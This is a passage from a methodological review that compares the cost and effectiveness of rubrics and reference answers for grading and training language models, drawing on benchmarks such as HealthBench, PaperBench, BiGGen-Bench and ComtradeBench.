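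*Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* proposes that automation mostly shifts work from writing to validation and repair instead of removing it. PPT-Eval is consistent with this. The programming tasks in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* suggest that some of the checking can be automated too. Models built the tasks from recorded coding sessions, and 242 of 338 candidates passed a series of checks. Each finished task took an average of 18.2 million input tokens, including those used on rejected candidates. The checking relies on running tests, so it would not work for medical advice.

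### Applying a rubric

The time a person needs to apply a rubric ranges from about a minute to several days. In *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models* (2025), teachers needed an average of 1.4 minutes to score one short student reflection with a rubric. A small model scored a reflection and wrote feedback on it for less than a fifth of a cent.

PaperBench estimates that grading one submission takes 12 hours of expert time, valued at $1,200, but elsewhere it reports that grading took tens of hours in early trials. The lower figure allows less than two minutes per leaf for an average rubric, which seems fast for someone reading unfamiliar code. In 2025, the paper's usual model judge, o3-mini, cost about $66 per submission, or 16 cents per leaf. Grading only the code leaves cost about $10. As judges, GPT-4o-mini cost $8 per submission and o1 cost $830.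 Even at $66, grading cost much less than having o1 attempt a paper for 12 hours, which cost roughly $400.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess model-written legal work by scoring it with a rubric and by choosing the better of two documents. Choosing took less than half as long and better recovered the order of quality that the researchers had built into the documents. The dataset represents about $48,500 of lawyers' time, with some hours valued at $1,000 and others at $125, so hours are easier to compare across projects than dollars.

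### How many gradings repay a rubric?

A rubric saves money if a model can apply it often enough to replace expensive expert reviews. Let *W* be the cost of writing and checking the rubric, *e* the cost of an expert reviewing one answer, and *m* the cost of a model grading one answer. The rubric has paid for itself after

$$n=\frac{W}{e-m}$$

gradings, rounded up. The table works this out for three cases, with expert time at $100 an hour. The $30 rubric is based on the clinical study. The 14-minute review comes from *ExpertQA* (2023), in which experts spent an average of 13.83 minutes assessing each question and answer. The three-minute review, the $0.10 model judge and the 60-hour rubric are assumptions. The last column adds one revision that costs half as much as the original rubric.

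| Case | Rubric | Expert review of one answer | Model judge, per answer | Gradings to repay | Gradings to repay with one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answer, careful review | $30 | $23 (14 minutes) | $0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Medical answer, quick review | $30 | $5 (3 minutes) | $0.10 | 7 | 10 |
| Research replication | $6,000 (60 hours) | $1,200 (12 hours) | $66 | 6 | 8 |

The most expensive rubric recovers its cost about as quickly as the cheap one does when reviews are quick, because reviewing a replication without a rubric would also be expensive. The replication row uses 12 hours for an expert's review with or without the rubric, but nobody has measured whether the two would take the same time.

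In the clinical study, seven versions of Hyperscribe produced 57,610 notes, so the clinicians' 919 hours cost about $1.60 per note. Even a one-minute review of every note would have cost slightly more.

Repeated revisions can make a rubric more expensive than expert review, because each revision has to recover its cost before the next one is needed. In the replication row, a $3,000 revision takes three gradings to recover its cost. Expert review would therefore be cheaper if agents revealed a serious flaw in the rubric after every second submission and each flaw cost $3,000 to fix.

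Revising a rubric also makes old and new scores hard to compare unless the judge regrades the old answers. At $66 each, regrading all 646 PaperBench runs would cost about $42,600, far more than revising one rubric, though a change to a single paper's rubric would affect only that paper's runs. Gill and colleagues plan to archive each old version of their benchmark so that earlier results can still be interpreted. They have also committed to rechecking by hand 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose correct answers depend on websites that may change.

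A rubric can also become too easy, even if it contains no mistakes. By the fifth version of Hyperscribe, at least a quarter of scores were 100%, so the rubrics could no longer distinguish between many of the notes. Clinicians would have to write harder criteria to measure further progress.

These sums count a model's grade as equal to an expert's review, but it is often worth less because an expert can notice a wrong dose that the rubric doesn't cover. They also leave out the comparison with reference answers, which an expert also writes once and a model can use to grade any number of new answers. A rubric is therefore cheaper than a reference answer only if it takes less time to write and check, or costs less to apply. HealthBench's judge grades each criterion separately, so a typical rubric needs 11 model calls per answer, while grading against a reference answer can take only one.

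### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No study appears to have timed the same experts writing both reference answers and rubrics for the same tasks, so the claim that rubrics take less work remains largely untested. Three of the projects above offer indirect evidence.

PPT-Eval estimated that a person could complete an easy task in a minute or less and a medium one in two to five minutes, while hard tasks might take longer. A finished slide deck could serve as the reference, so for most of the tasks a reference would have taken far less time than a rubric, which took 75 minutes of human work. The rubric, however, could accept more than one good deck.

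Gill and colleagues come closest to measuring the time spent on both the reference and the rubric. For each of their original tasks, someone made an ideal document, called a gold artifact. Editing logs suggest that this took about three hours on average. If the 9 to 18 hours for a whole task include those three, the instructions and grading program took 6 to 15. However, the three-hour and 9-to-18-hour figures come from different methods, and some of the 9 to 18 hours went on inventing the task. The team also needed the ideal document to debug the grading program, so it had to spend time on both.

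In PaperBench, by contrast, the best human attempts at replicating a paper had earned less than half the marks after 48 hours, so a complete replication would probably have taken much longer. Writing a rubric took many tens of hours, so it seems to save time over a full replication, at least when the paper's author is there to help.

Together, these projects suggest that rubrics become cheaper relative to reference answers as tasks get longer. A rubric costs many times as much as the reference for a five-minute task, perhaps two to five times as much for a three-hour task, and probably less for a task lasting weeks. This pattern could easily be wrong, because it comes from only three projects, which used different kinds of rubrics and counted hours differently.

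A proper test would give experts unfamiliar tasks of different lengths. Half the experts would write the reference answer first and half the rubric first, because whichever comes first includes the time spent working out the answer. Timing would continue until each product passed the same check, such as helping a judge rank known good answers above known bad ones, because the product that took less time might otherwise just be less finished.

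## Grading experiments that remove the criteria or the reference answer

A rubric that costs less than a reference answer saves money only if judges grade as well with it. Several research groups have tested what the criteria and the reference answer each contribute by having judges grade the same answers with both, and again with one or both removed. Their results differ on which matters more.

### Exam questions with official answers

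Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Lin's term "rubric" includes the official answer as well as the criteria and the marks for each level of performance. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each wrote answers at three levels of reasoning effort. These six configurations then graded all the answers. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the criteria and then the official answer too.

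Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}+\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The first variance measures how far apart the answers are, the second how much the judges differ in overall leniency, and the third everything else, such as one judge's liking for a particular answer. The ICC is 1 when it makes no difference which judge grades an answer, and 0 when the scores provide no information about the answers.

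The ICC can fall even if the judges disagree no more than before. Suppose their scores for the same answer typically differ from its average by 0.08 of full marks. If the answers' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0064), or 0.86. If the answers are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same disagreement gives an ICC of 0.28. A low ICC can therefore mean that judges disagree, that they give every answer much the same mark, or both.

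| | Official answer and criteria | Official answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.628 |
| Change in average score, as a share of full marks | – | +0.016 | +0.074 |
| Median spread between answers, compared with having both | 100% | 114% | 68% |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous, less consistent and worse at telling answers apart. The last row covers only the five questions on which the answers differed much. The spread stayed at 108% and 102% on a mathematics question and a civics question that a judge could work out without the official answer, but fell to between 30% and 36% on questions that a judge could check only against it. Since the median across the five questions was 68%, only two of them can have fallen that far.

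Lin concludes that the official answer provides nearly all the benefit, but the experiment has no condition in which judges see the criteria without the official answer. It shows that an official answer can replace criteria on these questions, but not whether criteria could replace the official answer, which a team that wants to avoid writing references needs to know.

The experiment is also small. Three of the 12 questions are essays for which the examining board publishes no official answer, so removing their criteria left the judge with neither criteria nor a reference answer. Lin learned little from the essays, because the judges gave all six writers nearly the same marks whichever aids the judges had. Each judge graded each answer only once per condition in this comparison. No human examiner marked any of the answers, so the ICC measures only agreement among the models.

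Lin checked for errors shared by all the judges at the two ends of the scale. With the full rubric, blank answers always scored zero and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks, but most answers a judge has to grade fall between those extremes.

### Comparing the judges with people

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested all four combinations of including or omitting the criteria and the reference answer. They used BiGGen-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks including reasoning, tool use and following instructions. Its hand-written criteria describe what deserves each score from 1 to 5, and its reference answers are examples of a 5. The table shows the correlation between the judge's scores, averaged over five gradings, and the human scores.

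| Judge sees | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria lowered the correlation more than removing the reference did for both judges. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.179 higher with both aids than with neither. The criteria alone produced 84% of that gain, and the reference alone 58%. For Llama, the figures were 80% and 71%. On these tasks, then, criteria were a good but incomplete substitute for a reference answer.

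Removing both the criteria and the reference answer also caused a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. For GPT-4o, the separate losses were 0.075 and 0.028, a total of 0.103, but the loss from removing both was 0.179. This is probably because the criteria and the reference overlap, so each can partly make up for the absence of the other.

These criteria describe points on a scale, unlike HealthBench's. When Yamauchi and colleagues kept only the descriptions of scores 1 and 5, the judges agreed with people at least as well as they did with all five descriptions. If the people who scored the answers had used the same descriptions, a judge given those descriptions would agree with them more.

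### Writing tasks

Experiments on creative and professional writing suggest the opposite. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with writing expertise rate model-written texts, then checked whether GPT-5.2 preferred the same text in each pair as the raters did. The tasks were filling a gap in a text, expanding an outline, editing a draft, and writing a whole text from a short instruction. The researchers then removed parts of GPT-5.2's grading prompt.

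| Task | Full prompt | Without the rubric | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap | 88% | 76% | 72% |
| Expanding an outline | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Editing a draft | 90% | 74% | 64% |
| Writing from an instruction | 92% | 72% | 56% |
| Average | 89.5% | 75% | 64% |

Without the reference, GPT-5.2 did barely better than chance (50%) at judging texts written from an instruction, even though it still had the rubric. Every figure is a multiple of two, which suggests only 50 pairs per task, so the 4-point difference between removing the rubric and removing the reference on the first task is two pairs. Across all four tasks, the 11-point difference is about 22 pairs in 200, which is harder to attribute to chance.

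The reference may have mattered so much because of how the researchers built the tasks. They started from professional stories, essays, reports and contracts, and worked backwards to an instruction that could have produced each one. English instructions for a whole text average 67 tokens, compared with 1,624 for the references, so much of what the original writer was trying to do appears only in the reference. The references are also unusually good, because the researchers replaced the professional's text with a model's whenever the model's won a blind comparison, which happened 10.5% of the time.

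### Law and programming exams

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three LLMs graded 15 essay answers to Thai bar-exam questions with access to the official grading regulation and a reference answer written by the examiners. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

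| Judges see | Alpha among the three models |
|---|---|
| Regulation and model answer | 0.77 |
| Model answer only | 0.57 |
| Regulation only | 0.47 |

Removing the criteria reduced agreement here, unlike in Lin's experiment. Removing the model answer reduced it more, but with 15 answers the two results are too close to say confidently which aid helps more. The 95% interval for the 0.77 result runs from 0.54 to 0.91.

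The regulation also can't work properly without the official answer. It sorts answers into tiers according to whether the final answer matches the official one and how good the reasoning is. A judge without the official answer has to solve the legal problem before applying the first half of the test. Removing the official answer thus disabled part of the criteria too, so this experiment probably underestimates how well self-contained criteria could work.

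Three human examiners with both the criteria and the reference answer reached an alpha of only 0.36. Almost all of the difference came from three answers that gave the right result without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The regulation does not settle which examiners are right. The three models gave them between 5.5 and 7. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

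*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used far more human marks. Two people independently graded each of 570 students on a computer-vision exam worth 35 points, and their marks differed by 2.61 points on average. Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap model, differed from the average of the two by 3.34 points when it had the full prompt. Its error rose to 4.13 without the reference solution, but fell slightly, to 3.22, when the breakdown of marks for each item was removed instead. But the question's rubric stayed in the prompt throughout, so removing the breakdown took away only some of the detail in the criteria.

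Removing the solution also made Flash-Lite grade more leniently. Its marks went from an average of 1.78 points too low to 3.30 points too high, a shift of about 15% of full marks. Lin found similar inflation. This probably happens because a judge without the right answer overlooks mistakes and gives credit for them.

A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an error of 1.23 on the first 100 students. Its error rose to 1.63 without the solution and to 1.60 without the general grading guidelines, so the two helped this model about equally. Removing the breakdown again made almost no difference.

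### A rubric that scored invented data as highly as real data

The rubrics in the removal experiments at least mention the right content, but *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports one that omits it. In the paper's own benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from a simulated online database that produces errors and duplicates. The original scorer is a fixed program that applies a 100-point rubric, so no language model can misread a criterion.

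The program awards thirty of the points for "correctness" by comparing the number of records in the file with the number the agent reports having submitted. It awards other points for things like logging a retry after an error. No criterion compares the records with the true ones, although the researchers could easily do this because their own software generates the data.

To test the scorer, they gave it three files with equally tidy reports. One held 2,345 correct records, one held 2,345 records with invented identification numbers, and one was empty. They also calculated each file's F1 score (1 is a perfect match) against the true records.

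| File | Rubric score | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1 |
| Invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| Empty | 0.648 | 0 |

In a related test, correct records scored 0.398 lower with a contradictory report than with a truthful one. The rubric therefore penalised false reports heavily but did not penalise false data.

The problem also affected real submissions. When seven models had to handle the errors and duplicates themselves, four submitted perfect records in all five runs. Those four models' average rubric scores ranged from 0.768 to 0.948. Llama-3.3-70B submitted no correct records and still averaged 0.523.

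This is a gap in the rubric, with no judge error. One more criterion, requiring the record numbers to match the true ones, would have closed the gap, but a judge needs the true records to apply it. The case is extreme, and no domain expert approved the rubric. Zhang and colleagues also examined the scorers of eight other agent benchmarks and found that none relied purely on format and self-reports, as this one did. Still, the case shows that a detailed rubric with six weighted headings can reveal very little about whether the work is right.

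### What could explain the different results

The experiments differ in their tasks, criteria, judges and measures all at once, and few of them tried every combination.

| Experiment | Judges compared with | Removal that did more harm | What was not tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, school exams | each other | unknown | criteria without the answer |
| Yamauchi and colleagues, mixed tasks | people | criteria | – |
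| Feng and colleagues, writing | people | reference | removing both |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues, law essays | each other | reference, by a small margin | removing both |
| Habibullah and colleagues, programming, Flash-Lite | people | reference | removing the whole rubric |

A reference should be most useful when a task has only one right answer, because any departure from it is then a mistake. The school and programming exams fit this explanation, as does the smaller role of references on BiGGen-Bench, but the writing tasks contradict it. Without the reference, the judge lost 16 points on filling a gap, which leaves a writer the least freedom, and 36 points on writing from a short instruction, which leaves the most. A reference can evidently help in ways other than supplying the right answer, for instance by showing the judge what professional work looks like. Nobody has varied the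 number of acceptable answers while holding the criteria and the judge constant, so the one-right-answer explanation remains mostly untested.

Researchers have tested the effect of a judge's strength more directly by giving different judges the same aids. When both aids were removed, Llama's correlation with human judgments fell by 0.295 and GPT-4o's by 0.179. In Lin's experiment, a judge's reasoning effort made little difference until the official answer was removed. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores then differed from the originals by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics help small judges most, and Farrow and colleagues found the same for detailed medical criteria.

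Letting a judge reason before scoring may also help make up for a missing reference answer. Yamauchi and colleagues also used a set of answers designed to expose judges' biases, and measured how consistently GPT-4o scored the same answer five times. Removing the reference cut its consistency from 0.855 to 0.647 when it had to score immediately, but made no real difference when it could reason first (0.865 against 0.869), perhaps because it was working out its own reference.

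A reference solution or marking scheme can also make a weak judge less accurate. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared grading with both against grading with neither, and some small models did worse with both. On the computer-vision exam, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B marked students more than 7 points too low on average, and its error fell by 3.12 points when the researchers removed the reference solution. It may have been penalising students for writing code that differed from the reference, though removing the reference solution did not bring a similar improvement on a second exam.

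Judge strength therefore affects how much grading worsens when the criteria or the reference answer is removed. It explains less about which removal does more harm, because GPT-4o and Llama both graded worse without the criteria than without the reference, while the much newer GPT-5.2 graded worse without the reference.

**Agreement among judges or with people.** When GPT-4o graded BiGGen-Bench responses without the criteria or the reference answer, its correlation with people fell from 0.666 to 0.487, but its consistency with itself barely changed, from 0.908 to 0.896. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) compared different judge models, using a method that rewrote unclear rubrics without any human marks. After the rewrite, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people.

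On the bar exam, for example, Akarajaradwong and colleagues extended their panel to 26 models, and none consistently shared the strict examiner's reading of the three disputed answers. A researcher who looked only at agreement among the models would not know that a qualified examiner had read the regulation differently.

So without the criteria, Lin's judges might have agreed with each other just as well but less with the examiners, since criteria record how examiners want to divide the marks. Testing this would require human marks for Lin's answers. But the choice of measure can't explain why the results for the mixed tasks and the writing tasks conflict, because both of those studies compared judges with people.

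The most promising explanation for that disagreement seems to be how much of the reference the criteria repeat. BiGGen-Bench has criteria written for each task, which can include much of the information a judge would get from the reference. The writing study used one evaluation prompt for each of its four kinds of task, so its rubric could describe good editing in general but not what a particular edit should achieve. ComtradeBench's criteria contain nothing from the true records.

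*Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) trained small models to score short school answers using a rubric and a sample solution written by a language model. Leaving out the solution changed their F1 score by only 0.1 points on average. The rubric apparently already contained what the models needed, although the sample solution may have been poor. Trained scorers may also behave differently from prompted judges.

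Criteria also have to restate the reference accurately. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), models drafted rubrics for judging software fixes. Errors in some drafts led the judge to accept fixes that didn't work. After people corrected the drafts, the share of accepted fixes that were valid rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

The medical experiment by Farrow and colleagues described earlier comes closest to a direct test. Removing the criteria about specific facts took away most of a detailed rubric's advantage on the hardest falsehoods. But models wrote that rubric, and the judge never had a reference answer. Nobody has yet graded the same answers using expert-written rubrics and versions of them without the facts that reveal the answer, each with and without a reference. If overlap is the explanation, the reference should add little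 to the original rubrics and a lot to the versions without those facts.

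## Training experiments that compare rubric and reference rewards

Researchers can also compare rubrics and reference answers by training one copy of a model with each and seeing which copy improves more. This test differs from grading because a model can still improve when its judge makes many random mistakes, but one consistent mistake can ruin the training. Gunjal and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of this kind in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

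### How the rubrics and rewards worked

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions that already had reference answers, some written by experts and some by strong models. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. Each model received a question with its reference answer and produced 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

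The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested both explicit and implicit aggregation. Explicit aggregation used fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided. Implicit aggregation, in which the judge gave a single rating, worked better overall.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For comparison, they trained other copies on ratings that the same judge gave either without any aid or with the reference answer. A copy trained with the generic rubric did worse than the copies trained with question-specific rubrics.

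### Six kinds of training on the same questions

The researchers ran a controlled comparison on HealthBench, which has physician-written rubrics and, for most questions, an ideal answer vetted by clinicians. They trained on about 3,500 questions and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in this comparison use implicit aggregation.

| What the model learned from | Score on held-out questions |
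|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge with no aid | 23.9% |
| Judge with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a model's rubric, written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Judge with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge with a model's rubric, written from the reference | 35.9% |

The model trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 3.1 points higher than the one trained with reference answers. This is the most useful comparison for anyone deciding what to ask experts for. However, the same group of physicians wrote the rubrics for the test questions, so training on their rubrics prepares a model for this particular test.

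The model trained with a judge that saw a reference answer scored 7.8 points higher than the one trained with an unaided judge. A model trained to imitate the expert answers scored 11.3 points lower than the one whose judge used them for comparison. This may be because physicians' answers omit much of what HealthBench's rubrics reward, as they did on ClinConsensus, and a model that copies them learns to omit it too.

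As a training reward, a rubric written from an expert's reference answer beat the answer alone by 4.2 points. Part of the gain may come from dividing the answer into criteria. But o3-mini wrote the rubrics and could have added knowledge that a judge given only the reference answer would not have received.

The score fell by 3.9 points when the rubric writer did not see the reference answer. The best rubrics in the table therefore needed an expert's answer first. Physicians did not have to write criteria for them, but somebody still had to write or vet the answers, so some of the expert work shifted to that step.

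So rubrics with no expert input still led to a gain of 8.1 points over the unaided judge. In further runs, six models wrote rubrics without references, and the resulting scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%. Even rubrics by Qwen-7B-Instruct led to a score of 31.9%, about the same as reference answers. Qwen-7B-Instruct probably knows less medicine than GPT-4o-mini, so its rubrics are unlikely to have helped by giving the judge new facts. I think rubrics helped because a list makes the judge check for completeness, which HealthBench also rewards.

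*Many Voices, One Reward*, a 2026 paper, suggests that rubrics written without a reference answer can still be improved. Its method has a model draft criteria from several roles, also without a reference, and scored 3.4 points higher than the best single-role reward on the hardest HealthBench questions.

Gunjal and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so differences of about a point may be chance. They report 35.9% for o3-mini's reference-based rubrics in one place and 37.2% in another, for what looks like the same set-up. This 1.3-point gap is larger than the 1.1 points between the physicians' rubrics and the model's. They also write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the reference reward, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

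In the runs that reached 37.2%, removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The researchers suspect the pitfall criteria didn't help because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes will matter.

### Did rubrics make the judge more accurate?

To test the judges directly, Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 clinician-vetted answers and had o3 write a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning or adding outdated advice. They checked by hand that the new versions were worse. Judges of several sizes then rated both versions from 1 to 10, and a judge was counted as correct if it rated the original higher.

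Rubrics raised accuracy for every judge, with the largest gains for the smallest judges. Rubrics written without a reference answer also improved accuracy over using no rubric, but by less. These results appear only in a chart, without exact figures.

The advantage of the reference-based rubrics probably comes from the test's design. If o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote a rubric from the vetted answer, the rubric lists what that answer contains, and the judge has to prefer that same answer to a damaged copy. A judge given the reference answer itself would have at least as large an advantage, but the test did not include one.

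They also trained models with four different judges. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gain was 0.1 points with the 14B version, 0.8 with the 32B version and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge, but the gains did not shrink steadily as judges got larger.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an even smaller judge, built on a 1.7B model. They trained a simple classifier to read the verdict on each criterion from the model's internal activations, rather than asking the model for it, and used GPT-4o's verdicts as training examples. Training with this judge raised another model's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts led to a score of 0.594 and took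 10.7 times as much judging time. These are rubric scores, so they don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

### How far to trust the HealthBench result

HealthBench grades with rubrics, so it may favour models trained with rubrics. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, avoids this problem because it is multiple-choice. In the main experiment, rubric training beat training with an unaided judge by up to 31% on HealthBench but only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. Gunjal and colleagues claim only small gains over the reference reward.

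GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing. If it overrates long answers, for example, a model could learn to write them and score higher on the test without giving better advice. Mahmoud and colleagues regrade trained models' answers with three stronger judges to detect such gains.

A third limitation is that a 7B model can learn a lot from any reasonable reward. A stronger model may already cover the obvious points, and a useful rubric would then have to reward something subtler.

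### Tests with fixed answers

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 10,000 questions from subjects such as physics, chemistry and finance, then tested them on benchmarks with known answers instead of rubrics. They used OpenAI's o3 to write a detailed reference answer to each training question, discarded those with a wrong final result, and used o3 again to write a rubric from each remaining reference. The table gives the average scores after training with three different rewards.

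| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right or wrong | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| Judge's rating against a reference | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Rubric | 43.6 | 53.7 |

Models trained with the rubric scored higher than those trained with the reference, by 0.2 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. Of the 12 separate test scores, 7 were higher with the rubric for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. The researchers saved ten versions of each model during training and reported the best, and that selection alone could produce differences of this size.

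Most of the rubric's benefit came from criteria that state intermediate or final results. With these alone, the 7B model averaged 53.5, and adding criteria about the reasoning process raised the average by only 0.2 points. These rubrics therefore worked mainly as reference answers divided into steps.

The right-or-wrong reward has a further disadvantage, because training learns only from differences within a group of answers. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* answers in a group get the same mark is

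$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) consider a hard question that a model answers correctly with probability *p* = 0.1. They calculate that if the model gives eight answers, each marked only right or wrong, there is a 43% chance that all eight get the same reward, almost always because all eight are wrong. A reward with partial credit can still score the closest wrong answer above the others.

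Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite search queries at the investment company Vanguard. They asked experts to assess about 100 rewrites and explain their assessments, then condensed the explanations into four criteria. A reward that combined this rubric with a graded search score distinguished between rewrites in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a right-or-wrong reward. The combined reward improved search results by up to 6.7%.

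The researchers say their method needs no correct answer for each query, but the search score depends on finding passages that contain the correct answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving partial credit than for replacing references. Rating answers from 1 to 10 against a reference also gives partial credit, which may be why the reference reward did slightly better than the right-or-wrong reward in Bi and colleagues' results.

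### A case where the reference did better on HealthBench

In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) got a very different result on medical questions. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro read web documents and write about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric. They then trained Qwen3-4B on the same questions with four rewards, using Qwen3-32B as the rubric judge. The seven tests include HealthBench and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format. The last column shows the average without IFEval.

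| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven tests | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no aid | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| General criteria | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Reference answer | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

On HealthBench, the model trained with the reference answer scored 8.7 points higher than the one trained with the question-specific rubric, which scored lower than the model trained with neither. A rubric-based test like HealthBench evidently doesn't always favour a model trained on rubrics.

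Li and colleagues emphasise the average of all seven tests, where the question-specific rubric came first and the reference last. But without IFEval, general criteria come first, and the rubric and the reference are 0.1 points apart.

The collapse on IFEval is still a serious fault. Li and colleagues point out that following instructions depends on meeting explicit constraints, not on resembling one target answer. If a user asks for three sentences without commas, a model that has learned to imitate typical reference answers may ignore both constraints. A rubric can include each one as a criterion.

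The two studies' conflicting results on HealthBench are harder to explain. Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench questions, while only 14% of the ARES questions were medical. The judges, the models and the origin of the reference answers also differed. Any of these differences could contribute, and neither study varied them one at a time while still comparing the two rewards.

### Rubrics drawn from research papers

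Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write research plans, a task with many good answers. Llama 4 Maverick read published papers and extracted a research goal, a rubric and a summary of the paper's own solution from each. Claude Sonnet 4 then selected the best examples and cut each rubric to ten criteria. One extracted goal was to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. Its rubric required, among other things, that the method work without manual intervention and include a way to determine when to stop making changes.

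A frozen copy of the untrained model served as the judge and was given both the rubric and the reference solution. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. Because longer plans can meet more criteria, the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

They tested the contribution of the reference solution on a 4B model, with Claude Sonnet 4 grading the results.

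| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Rubric, judge without the reference solution | 20.0% |
| Rubric, judge with the reference solution | 21.7% |

Adding the reference to the rubric gained only 1.7 points, perhaps because the rubric already contained most of what mattered. The references were also poor, meeting just 24.1% of the criteria, because Llama 4 Maverick had left out important details. Goel and colleagues did not test the reference without the rubric, so they cannot say which helps the judge more.

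Imitating the references made the model much worse, because it learned their style but began to miss explicit requirements. This is a weakness of imitation and doesn't show that references make bad rewards. In Li and colleagues' experiments, imitating the references even gave a higher average (49.7) than rewarding similarity to them (46.3).

The human study used a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the plans it wrote for 100 research goals before and after training, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. The plans' average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

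The experts preferred the trained model's plans 77% of the time for meeting the requirements and 73% for designing sound experiments, but only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility. Training had made the plans more thorough and more complicated, as one might expect from a reward that counts criteria. The experts also graded the plans against the rubrics, so the criteria may have influenced their preferences.

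### Larger models and human preferences

The direct comparisons between rubric and reference rewards all used automatic scoring and models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Some studies from 2026 use larger models or human preference judgments, but they don't include a reference-trained model for comparison.

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 355-billion-parameter model, on tasks in a simulated company, using expert-written rubrics as the reward. The share of new tasks it solved rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, an outside benchmark whose tasks include managing servers and synchronising databases. Training with expert rubrics can therefore improve a large model's performance on other kinds of work.

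The same researchers trained a 4B model to follow complicated instructions, using about 900 tasks with expert rubrics. It met 73.4% of the criteria on new tasks, up from 57.9%, and almost matched a model about 60 times its size that had not had this training. The training used the rubrics in place of reference answers, although an expert had written a reference response for each task before writing its rubric.

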